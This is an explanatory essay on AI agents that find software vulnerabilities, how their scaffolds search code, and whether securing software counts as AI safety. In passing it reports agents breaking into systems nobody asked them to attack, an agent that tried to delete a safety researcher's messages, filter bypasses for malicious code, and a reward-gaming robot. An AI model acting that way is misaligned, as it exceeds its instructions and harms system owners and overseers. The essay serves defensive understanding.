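# AI models that find software vulnerabilities: whether better security counts as AI safety, and how the models are assessed

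## What a software vulnerability is, and how AI models find them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read program code as well as write it. Since about 2024, developers have connected these models to programming tools and had them search software for flaws that an attacker could use. The models improved quickly, and by 2026 they were finding such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The software's maintainers can use the findings to fix it, but attackers can use the same findings and models to break into it. People therefore disagree about whether an AI system that makes software harder to attack contributes to AI safety or only to computer security.

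### One invented flaw

Suppose a library's website has a guest-book program. A visitor sends a message and a number giving its length, and the program sends the message back as confirmation. The program doesn't check that the number is correct. If a visitor sends five letters but gives the length as 500, the program returns the five letters and the next 495 characters in its memory, which may include another visitor's address.

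The missing check is a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, the glossary of an international effort to catalogue such flaws, adds that the flaw must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means it lets someone read or change what they should not, or stop the software from working. The guest book's flaw harms confidentiality. Many programming errors, such as a page showing the wrong date, do none of these things and so are not vulnerabilities.

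An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. For the guest book, it would be a few lines of code. For a modern browser, writing the exploit can take more skill than finding the flaw, because the browser has several layers of defense. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that "finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable."

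The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the guest book's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it. Once the maker releases a corrected version, the flaw becomes an *n-day* on every machine that still runs the old one, such as that of a second library that has not updated its website since spring.

If the guest book is open source, anyone may read and reuse its code, and the person responsible for it is called its *maintainer*, often a volunteer. When the flaw becomes public, an organization authorized by the CVE Program, in many cases the software's own maker, assigns it a unique number and publishes a *CVE record* describing it. People can use the number to make sure they are discussing the same flaw.

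A *severity rating* grades the harm that a vulnerability could do. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The database scores only a flaw's innate characteristics, so the guest book would get the same score whether one village library used it or ten thousand hospitals did. Under the database's rules as of June 2024, its staff assume the worst where a maker withholds details, so a flaw with no published details scores 10.0. A count of critical flaws can therefore include some that are rated critical only because their details are unpublished.

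### From mistake to repair

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people who find software flaws deal with the software's makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into six phases, from discovery to deployment. The table adds the original mistake as a step before these phases and traces the guest book example through every step.

| Stage | What happens to the guest book | Where an attacker can step in |
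|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The programmer leaves out the length check and publishes the program | The flaw is already usable by anyone who notices it |
| Discovery | A researcher notices the missing check | An attacker who gets there first holds a zero-day |
| Private report | The researcher writes to the maintainer and tells nobody else | The secret leaks, or an attacker finds the flaw independently |
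| Triage | The maintainer checks that the flaw is real, new and serious, and decides what to fix first | The same, for as long as the queue lasts |
| Patch | The maintainer adds the check and tests it | An incomplete fix leaves another way in |
| Public notice | The maintainer releases the new version and a CVE record appears | Attackers learn of the flaw along with everyone else |
| Installation | Each library updates its own copy | Every copy still on the old version is open to attack |

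The first stage can last for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. A model made by the researchers' employer, the AI developer Anthropic, found it. The flaw began in 2003 as a programming choice that was harmless until 2010, when someone reorganized the surrounding code and turned it into a vulnerability. Reviewers and testing tools then missed it for sixteen years. Despite the flaw's age and FFmpeg's wide use, the researchers do not rate it as critical and think an exploit would be hard to build.

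In *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw, but someone hostile may find it in the meantime. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the NSA and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide cautions that long periods of secrecy do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may discover the flaw on their own and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely.

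A patch protects only the machines where it is installed. In CERT/CC's list of roles, the tasks of finders, makers and coordinators end at publication. Installing the patch is left to whoever runs the software, who in the guest book example is a librarian.

Attackers have been exploiting flaws sooner. Google's security firm Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant examined, attackers first used 97 as zero-days. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a newer estimate of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. These averages leave out flaws that nobody exploited, and a few very early attacks can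 lower them considerably. They still suggest that, for the flaws attackers care about most, the private stages in the table give less protection than they once did.

### How an agent searches code

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, inside a program that engineers call a scaffold. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on such systems and describes a cycle in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next one. The actions for finding vulnerabilities include searching the code, compiling it, running it, and pausing it with a debugger to inspect its memory.

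Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code into a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially told it to find a vulnerability. To save effort, they first had the model grade each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that takes in raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. They then ran many copies of the model in parallel, starting with the highest-graded files, and gave each copy a different file so that they would not all return the same bug.

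In the guest book example, the agent might start by reading the function that receives messages and finding that the visitor supplies the length. It then forms the hypothesis that nothing compares this number with the message itself. The check may be in another file, so the agent follows the number through the code, builds the program and sends it a short message with a false length. If the reply is too long, the hypothesis is correct. If the program refuses the message, the agent looks for the line responsible, then revises the hypothesis or drops it. It finishes by writing either that it found nothing or a report with steps for reproducing the fault. In Anthropic's version, a fresh copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting, which filters out faults that would affect only one user in a million.

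Some agents then write the patch. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a common mistake, which is to block one way of using the flaw without fixing its cause. For example, a guest book that refuses messages claiming exactly 500 characters would pass the test in the report but still leak memory to anyone who claimed 499. An exploit that still works on the patched program shows that the patch failed, but an exploit that no longer works is weaker evidence that the patch succeeded.

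Real searches are less direct. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding zero-days, published parts of a run in which its agent Big Sleep examined SQLite, a widely used database program. The team showed the agent a recent code change and asked it to look for related problems. The agent's first test failed because it needed a component that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the code for a substitute, rewrote the test around a built-in feature, and crashed the program, though the crash came from a slightly different bug than the one it was pursuing. Its explanation of the fault, vague at first, became precise after the crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

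Two older automated methods do parts of this job. *Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. *Static analysis* examines the code without running it, often by comparing it with patterns of known mistakes. A crash found by fuzzing needs little interpretation, but a fuzzer reaches only the parts of a program that its operator has connected, and random inputs rarely satisfy complicated conditions. The standard fuzzing set-ups for SQLite either left out the component with the flaw or used an older version without the flaw. Project Zero ran a fuzzer on the right target for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. Static analysis can cover every line, but simple pattern matching misses some flaws and raises false alarms. It might well flag the place where the guest book copies a message, along with many harmless copies whose length is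 checked elsewhere. An agent can reason across files, test its guesses, and run fuzzers and static analyzers. None of these methods can certify that a program is free of flaws. CSET traces this limit to results such as Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide every interesting question about the behavior of arbitrary programs.

An agent spends most of its effort confirming suspected vulnerabilities. It can guess at one from a single suspicious passage of code, but to confirm the guess it has to trace how outside data could reach that passage, get the program to build and run, and construct an input that passes every check in the program along the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, measured the difference over 300 runs of one model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Verification took 73.8% of the time, and checking a hypothesis took 11.1 times as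 much effort as forming it. These figures are approximate, because another language model sorted the time into guessing and checking. In an average run, the agent formed 32 hypotheses and began checking 24 of them. Agents abandoned 63% of the checks they began. A second experiment supports the general picture. The researchers planted harmless decoys that looked like flaws and were very hard to rule out, and five models working under fixed budgets then found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities.

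Some kinds of flaw are easier to confirm than others. The guest book has a memory error, because it reads past the end of the space that holds the message. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects such errors as the program runs, so the agent gets a clear answer. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason for focusing on memory errors, and they report that all 112 of an earlier Anthropic model's findings in the Firefox browser were real. A logic flaw, such as an online shop accepting the same voucher twice, doesn't crash the program, and the agent can recognize it only if it knows how the shop meant vouchers to work. High accuracy on memory errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on logic flaws.

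Because most guesses fail, the cost of finding a vulnerability includes the whole search. Anthropic's researchers ran their agent on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The other runs produced several dozen more findings.

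### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

The Big Sleep team believed its SQLite find, published in 2024, was the first public example of an AI agent discovering an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The team called the results "highly experimental" and thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably do at least as well.

The systems of 2025 were better, though still uneven. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used a test called CyberGym to try agents on 188 open-source codebases. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports that the agents found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, but only around 2% of the total flaws. Zhang and colleagues note that an autonomous tool named XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report flaws to companies. Google's *A summer of security* claims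 that Big Sleep, working from a lead supplied by Google's threat-intelligence staff, found a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about. Google also said it had foiled an attack using the flaw, but SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company would not share any details of how it had done so.

Most of the vulnerability reports that software maintainers received in 2025 were bogus. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of cURL, a data-transfer tool used in cars, medical devices and many other products, told NPR that his project received 185 security reports that year and that fewer than 5% described real security problems. He was convinced that AI had written the bogus ones, and he stopped paying rewards for reports. Early in 2026, more reports arrived, and by Stenberg's estimate about 10% described a vulnerability.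 The larger change was that most of the others now described genuine but less serious bugs. In the first three months of 2026, his team found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in all of 2024 or all of 2025. Stamos links the improvement in such reports to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects. In March they still judged Opus 4.6, their model at the time, far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. But on April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, under which selected companies and open-source organizations would use the model to secure important software, without a public release. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the new model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and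 every major browser; in one experiment on Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding the details of the rest. The researchers said Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. They attributed the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at writing patches.

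## What safety and security mean when the subject is AI

Engineers usually use *safety* to mean protection against accidents, such as a bridge giving way in a storm, and *security* to mean protection against deliberate harm, such as someone cutting the bridge's cables. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.

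A single flaw can matter to both safety and security. If a library's online guest book doesn't check the stated length of a message, it can leak the contents of its memory when a visitor's browser miscounts the letters or when an attacker gives a false length on purpose.

The defenses still differ, because an attacker can respond to them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text by a public rule. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something changed on the way. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who deliberately alters the message and replaces the checksum with one that matches. To detect her changes, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key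 that she shares only with Bob.

### Two definitions for AI

Lin and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack, three properties that also appear in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. In their account, a security problem involves an asset worth protecting (such as the model or its training data), an adversary, and a weakness the adversary can use.

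Eric Rescorla, a longtime engineer of internet security standards, describes an AI product as bringing together many parties with little reason to trust one another: the company that runs the model, the websites that supply its training data, its customers, and whoever controls the outside documents and services it consults. His working draft from July, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), calls a problem a safety issue when none of these parties is malicious and a security issue when at least one is. By this definition, a chatbot that encourages an unhappy user to harm himself is a safety issue, while an email written to make a mail assistant leak its owner's messages is a security issue.

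Both definitions depend on intent and classify most failures the same way, but they differ on misuse. Lin and colleagues divide misuse between safety and security. They place it under safety when a user relies on false medical advice that a model gave because of limits in its training data, and under security when an attacker bypasses a chatbot's filters to obtain malicious code. They also list the prevention of "intentional misuse for generating disinformation or malicious code" under security.

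This last placement is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which covers only attacks on the AI system. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer and asks it for malicious code has not attacked the model. The victim is whoever owns the software that the code breaks into. Rescorla avoids this problem because a malicious user counts as a malicious party no matter who the victim is. He places the use of AI in cyberattacks under security, including finding vulnerabilities, writing malware and automating phishing.

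In practice, intent can be hard to see. Rescorla calls the line "somewhat blurry", especially where users don't know what limits the designers meant to impose. Models also refuse some harmless requests, so honest people learn to push back, for example by claiming they will lose their job if the model doesn't help. Intent seems especially hard to see in vulnerability discovery. A maintainer who wants to find the missing check in her guest book and a thief who wants to find it first could send a model the same code with the same request. By Rescorla's definition, only the thief's request raises a security issue, but its wording wouldn't show this.

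Another way of drawing the line relies less on intent. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, say that safety addresses the undesirable consequences of AI failures, while security protects particular components, properties or functions of AI systems. Under these definitions, one event can easily involve both kinds of failure. If an attacker disables a chatbot's content filter and the chatbot then gives a stranger dangerous advice, the disabled filter is a security failure and the advice is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues therefore say that security is often a precondition for safety.

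### Three things that people call AI security

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers who corrupt their training data or write inputs that make them misbehave. HiddenLayer, a company that sells such protection, reports that a US memorandum called NSPM-11 defines the term in roughly this way, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. The company distinguishes this from security tools powered by AI, which it says do not inherently protect the models. That distinction seems right, because finding flaws in other software does not make a model harder to trick, though HiddenLayer does have an interest in presenting its market as a separate field.

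People also use "AI security" for AI that attacks or defends other software. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo of the security company Pattern Labs and the research organization RAND, deals mainly with securing the most capable AI systems, but its summary describes a field that "spans securing AI systems and using AI for security purposes." Vulnerability discovery belongs to the second category, because the AI is a tool for examining other software, usually an ordinary browser, operating system or guest book.

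A third meaning is protecting AI developers from theft of their models. The *AI Security Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, describes the places where companies train and run their most capable systems as "high-value targets". A thief might break into a company's computers and copy the model. Rescorla describes a slower method called distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of doing this through more than 3 million exchanges. That is tiny by the industry's standards, since OpenAI reportedly served over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, and Rescorla doubts that developers can screen out all distillation queries.

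These activities can support one another. AI companies run ordinary software too, so an agent that finds vulnerabilities could search the programs that guard a model. Good protection against theft keeps a model with that skill away from criminals. Still, people who promise to spend money on "AI security" may mean different things by it. If a government paid developers to guard their models better, for example, that would not fix anything in the guest book.

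### The narrow and broad senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing harm that comes from an AI system's own behavior. Amodei, Olah and colleagues give an early version of this definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They write that people often use "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, and they define accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design. They treat privacy, security and fairness as worthwhile subjects but leave them to others.

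"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. That would be an accident in the paper's sense, even though it is an effective way to earn the reward, because the designers wanted a clean office.

In the broad sense, AI safety means reducing severe harm from AI, whatever its cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers three categories of risk: malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of human control; and systemic risks, including effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Only malfunctions would clearly count as AI safety as Amodei and colleagues described it ten years earlier. Lin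 and colleagues note that the report's previous edition, from 2025, explicitly counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

The broad sense has limits too, and they changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They intend their work to complement that of other bodies that consider the wider concerns, including a United Nations panel.

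Some researchers extend AI safety to the setting in which people use AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the accidents described in the 2016 paper with a 2022 list of unsolved problems by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. Their list includes "systemic safety", which concerns the larger context of a system's deployment, such as cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse. This makes the security of ordinary software relevant to AI safety, but whether fixing that software counts as AI safety is a separate question. Some of the same people have worked with both the narrow and broad senses. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, and Carlini later studied Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities at Anthropic, which was co-founded and is run by Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper.

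### Two governments rename their institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its stated goal, according to eWeek, was to "explore all the risks". On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

The UK government said in its press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. But Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused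 on security from the start.

eWeek called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. This may be compatible with what Kyle and Hogarth said. A team can spend its time on weapons and cyberattacks while its founding announcement promises a good deal more, and the new name then brings the promise into line with the work.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected on the day of the announcement that every harm on the new list had a clear perpetrator. The list left out harms without one, such as those caused by a model malfunctioning in a power grid or a financial market. The group compared this to worrying only about who is flying an airplane and not about whether the airplane is safe.

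Kyle's later statements partly answer the objection, whether or not he had it in mind. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement from February 24, he warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. In a letter that day to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the warning and explained that his department dealt with bias through other programs. On paper, then, the institute's work still included safety in the narrow sense, at least where the possible harm was grave, but not bias. The original press release had not mentioned misbehaving models, so the critics had reason to raise the objection.

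Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different worry. The UK institute was going to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and Khlaaf warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. Kyle's statement to Parliament does not resolve this concern, since it presents the UK institute's partnerships with the leading AI companies as a strength.

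On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST, the federal standards agency. The new name dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that AI systems would have to remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory.

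CAISI's tasks were more familiar than the rhetoric. It would evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" under voluntary agreements with developers, and it would represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. Covert, malicious behavior by AI systems appears on the list of tasks only in connection with adversaries' systems, and no item covers American models that misbehave unprompted.

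Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift toward the potential of commercial AI, though the institute would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Some advocates of AI oversight were content with that. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

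The new names made little formal difference for models that find vulnerabilities. Both governments' lists include cyberattacks or cybersecurity, and both bodies remained responsible for testing what models can do.

### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular events. The second column of the table follows the test of intent that Lin and colleagues share with Rescorla, and extends it to cases they do not discuss in exactly this form.

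| Case | Safety or security, by intent | AI safety in the narrow sense? | AI safety in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers take over a self-driving car | Security, with a safety failure if it crashes | Only if they fool the car's AI | Yes, if the AI adds to the danger |
| A well-protected medical system gives biased diagnoses | Safety | Yes | Depends on whether bias is in scope |
| A model helps a criminal find a flaw | Security | No, unless the developer meant it to refuse | Yes, if the harm could be severe |
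| A model attacks a system that nobody asked it to attack | Safety | Yes | Yes, if the harm could be severe |

Lin and colleagues use the example of a hacked self-driving car to show a security breach causing a safety failure. Whether this is an AI safety problem depends largely on how the car is hacked. The vehicle-hacking study their paper cites is a 2010 experiment on an ordinary automobile. Disabling the brakes would be just as dangerous to a human driver, so AI is almost incidental to that kind of attack. In *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, an attacker tricks the car into not recognizing pedestrians. There the harm comes through the AI's own behavior, so even the narrow sense of safety plausibly covers it, although an outsider provoked the behavior.

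Suppose a hospital's AI keeps patient records secure but diagnoses some groups of patients less accurately than others. This is a safety failure under both definitions, because nobody has attacked the system. Amodei and colleagues would also recognize it as one, since they list poorly curated training data as a source of accidents. Yet the British institute leaves bias to other programs, and Bengio and colleagues no longer treat it as a separate subject, though their coverage of reliability might include wrong diagnoses. The broad sense of safety, at least as institutions apply it, therefore does not always include everything in the narrow sense.

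A thief might give a model the guest book's code, and the model might find the missing check. If nobody designed the model to refuse such requests, it worked as intended and there was no accident. If its developer trained it to refuse and the thief persuaded it to help anyway, it behaved in a way its designers did not want, and the narrow sense of safety begins to apply. Whether the help counts as a failure of narrow safety therefore depends on whether the developer designed the model to refuse, which seems a weak basis for judging how dangerous the help was.

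The broad sense avoids this problem because it starts from the harm, as does Rescorla's remedy. He considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can download open models and undo the training that makes them refuse, so he concludes that policy has to focus on the downstream impacts. For the guest book, that would mean adding the missing check.

**The unrequested attack.** A maintainer might ask an agent to test a copy of the guest book, and the agent might go on to break into a second library's live website. Rescorla mentions a milder incident where an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. He thinks such events happen for the same reason a chatbot writes an unwanted sentence, which is that the model produces the wrong text. With an agent, the software around the model turns that text into an action. This is a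 safety issue because no person intended the harm.

Staff at the second library would see a break-in but might be unable to tell whether a person had ordered it. If investigators later found that a malicious web page had steered the agent, the break-in would count as a security issue under Rescorla's definition, though the damage would be the same. The definition is also unclear about a model that pursues a harmful aim of its own, because his list of potentially malicious parties has only providers, customers, and outside sources of data and services. Lin and colleagues class power-seeking by advanced AI as a safety issue, while *For Policy's Sake* puts stopping an agent from copying itself elsewhere under security.

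How the event is classified affects who investigates it and what the developer has to change. It matters less to the second library, because fixing the guest book would have kept out both the agent and the thief.

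## Whether making software more secure counts as AI safety

A repair that keeps out an agent and a thief alike looks like a contribution to AI safety, at least in the broad sense. The argument for counting it has three premises:

1. AI safety aims to reduce severe harm from AI.
2. Exploitable software is a main route to such harm. People who misuse models take this route, as do people who steal from AI developers or tamper with their systems, and AI agents that exceed their instructions.
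3. The fixes that AI finds reduce this harm on net, compared with what would have happened without them.

If all three premises are true, finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI is AI safety work. The first is largely a matter of definition. The third needs the most checking because its truth can vary from project to project.

### Where the argument comes from

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) included security among the problems of AI safety. It sorted research problems in machine learning (ML) into four groups, three of which mostly concern the model itself. Robustness is about whether the model withstands strange or hostile inputs, monitoring is about whether people can tell what it is doing, and alignment is about whether it pursues what people value. The fourth group, systemic safety, concerns the model's surroundings and includes using ML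 to detect intruders, find vulnerabilities in code and eventually repair them.

The researchers gave several reasons. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so someone who breaks into that software could take control of an autonomous AI. Some models may be unsuitable for wide release and need to be kept on secure computers. AI might also make hacking so cheap that attackers gain an advantage over defenders, and they could target power grids. These reasons cover misuse and theft, but not AI agents that break into systems unasked, as some have since done during tests. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly includes security under systemic safety, on the grounds that traditional security methods could help ensure that AI systems run in secure environments and consist of trustworthy software.

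A second source is the idea of defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restates the idea as speeding up technology in general while favoring whatever helps defenders more than attackers. Cyber defense is one of his four fields, alongside physical, biological and information defense. He adds that protection should not depend on giving central authorities more power or on assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

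Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed a more general principle in *Differential technology development*. Some technologies reduce the risks of others or can replace them at lower risk, as low-emission technologies do in climate policy. Governments and funders can therefore reduce risk by influencing which technologies arrive first. For software vulnerabilities, the principle would favor getting tools that repair them into use before tools that exploit them become common.

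*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how such a repair prevents harm. It describes a chain from the development of an AI capability to its eventual impact, and discusses where that chain could be broken. The table applies the chain to a thief who uses a model to attack the guest book.

| Step toward harm | In the guest-book example | How people could intervene |
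|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find the missing check | Train the model without this skill |
| Diffusion | The thief gets access to the model | Restrict who may use it |
| Use | The thief points the model at the guest book | *Avoidance*: deter him with a credible threat of prosecution |
| Initial harm | The thief reads other visitors' addresses | *Defense*: add the missing check before he arrives |
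| Impact | The thief uses the addresses for fraud | *Remedy*: warn and compensate the visitors |

Interventions at the first two steps change what AI can do or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from a capability, given that it exists and will spread. They think society will need more adaptation because restrictions get harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Restricting one developer's model doesn't stop people from using a cheaper model with the same abilities, but the added check works against both. Bernardi and colleagues list detecting and patching vulnerabilities as a defense against cyberterrorism, though they offer their examples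 as illustrations and don't vouch for each one.

### A repaired program and an unchanged model

The obvious objection to the first premise is that making software more secure doesn't change a model's own aims. An agent that tends to deceive its users or take access nobody gave it will still have that tendency after a maintainer fixes the guest book. Someone who uses "AI safety" only in the narrow sense could therefore say that the repair is not AI safety.

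The reply is that a model's aims are only one of the things that determine how much harm it does. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Here "vulnerability" means susceptibility to damage in general, including software flaws. The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, and the formula is not meant for calculation. A driver can reduce the risk of a car crash by slowing down, choosing less dangerous roads or wearing a seat belt, and each measure acts on a different factor. In the guest-book example, an agent willing to break in is the hazard, the website's presence on the internet is the exposure, and the missing check is the vulnerability. Alignment research tries to make the agent less willing to break in, while adding the check prevents even a willing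 agent from getting in that way.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers could compromise the software on which a well-behaved model runs, and then its aims may matter very little. They recommend working on all four groups of problems so that one layer of protection can catch what another misses. This seems a good reason to count security among the layers, but not to substitute it for alignment, because an agent that fails to break into one program can try something else.

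Another objection is that the first premise is too broad. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals as a way to limit the damage from cyberattacks. If everything that reduces severe harm from AI is AI safety work, then installing a hospital's backup generator is AI safety work too. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues avoid this result by defining ML safety as research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. This definition excludes installing generators, but read strictly, it also excludes most patches, because routinely running a code-repair tool is not research, even if developing the tool was.

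The other writers mostly avoid the question by using different terms. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation", and Sandbrink and colleagues use "innovation governance". Someone who uses "AI safety" only in the narrow sense can accept nearly everything these writers say about the value of repairs without calling repairs AI safety. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when a budget or a job title uses the phrase. For example, a funder who sets aside money for AI safety should say whether it can be spent on patches, because otherwise applicants will decide for themselves.

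### Harm that needs no software flaw

The second premise is that exploitable software is a main route to severe harm from AI. There are other routes, and some lead into the same computers, such as the personalized fraudulent emails that Bernardi and colleagues use to illustrate their chain. A criminal has a model write the emails, an employee believes one, and the criminal gets into the company's systems. Repairing the company's software would not prevent this. Bernardi and colleagues suggest training staff, warning them of suspicious messages and letting very few people see the most sensitive files.

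An agent may not need a software flaw to do damage either. The agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's messages presumably already had access to her mailbox, so even a perfectly secure mail program would carry out the deletion as requested. As people give agents more permissions, the agents can do more damage this way.

Some AI risks, such as engineered diseases, have little to do with computers, and more secure software would not do much about them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and rely on better defenses. For that to work, defenses would have to be effective in every relevant domain, including against all weapons of mass destruction. The paper calls this "a very strong requirement" and is pessimistic about meeting it, though it accepts that better defenses might avoid some risks.

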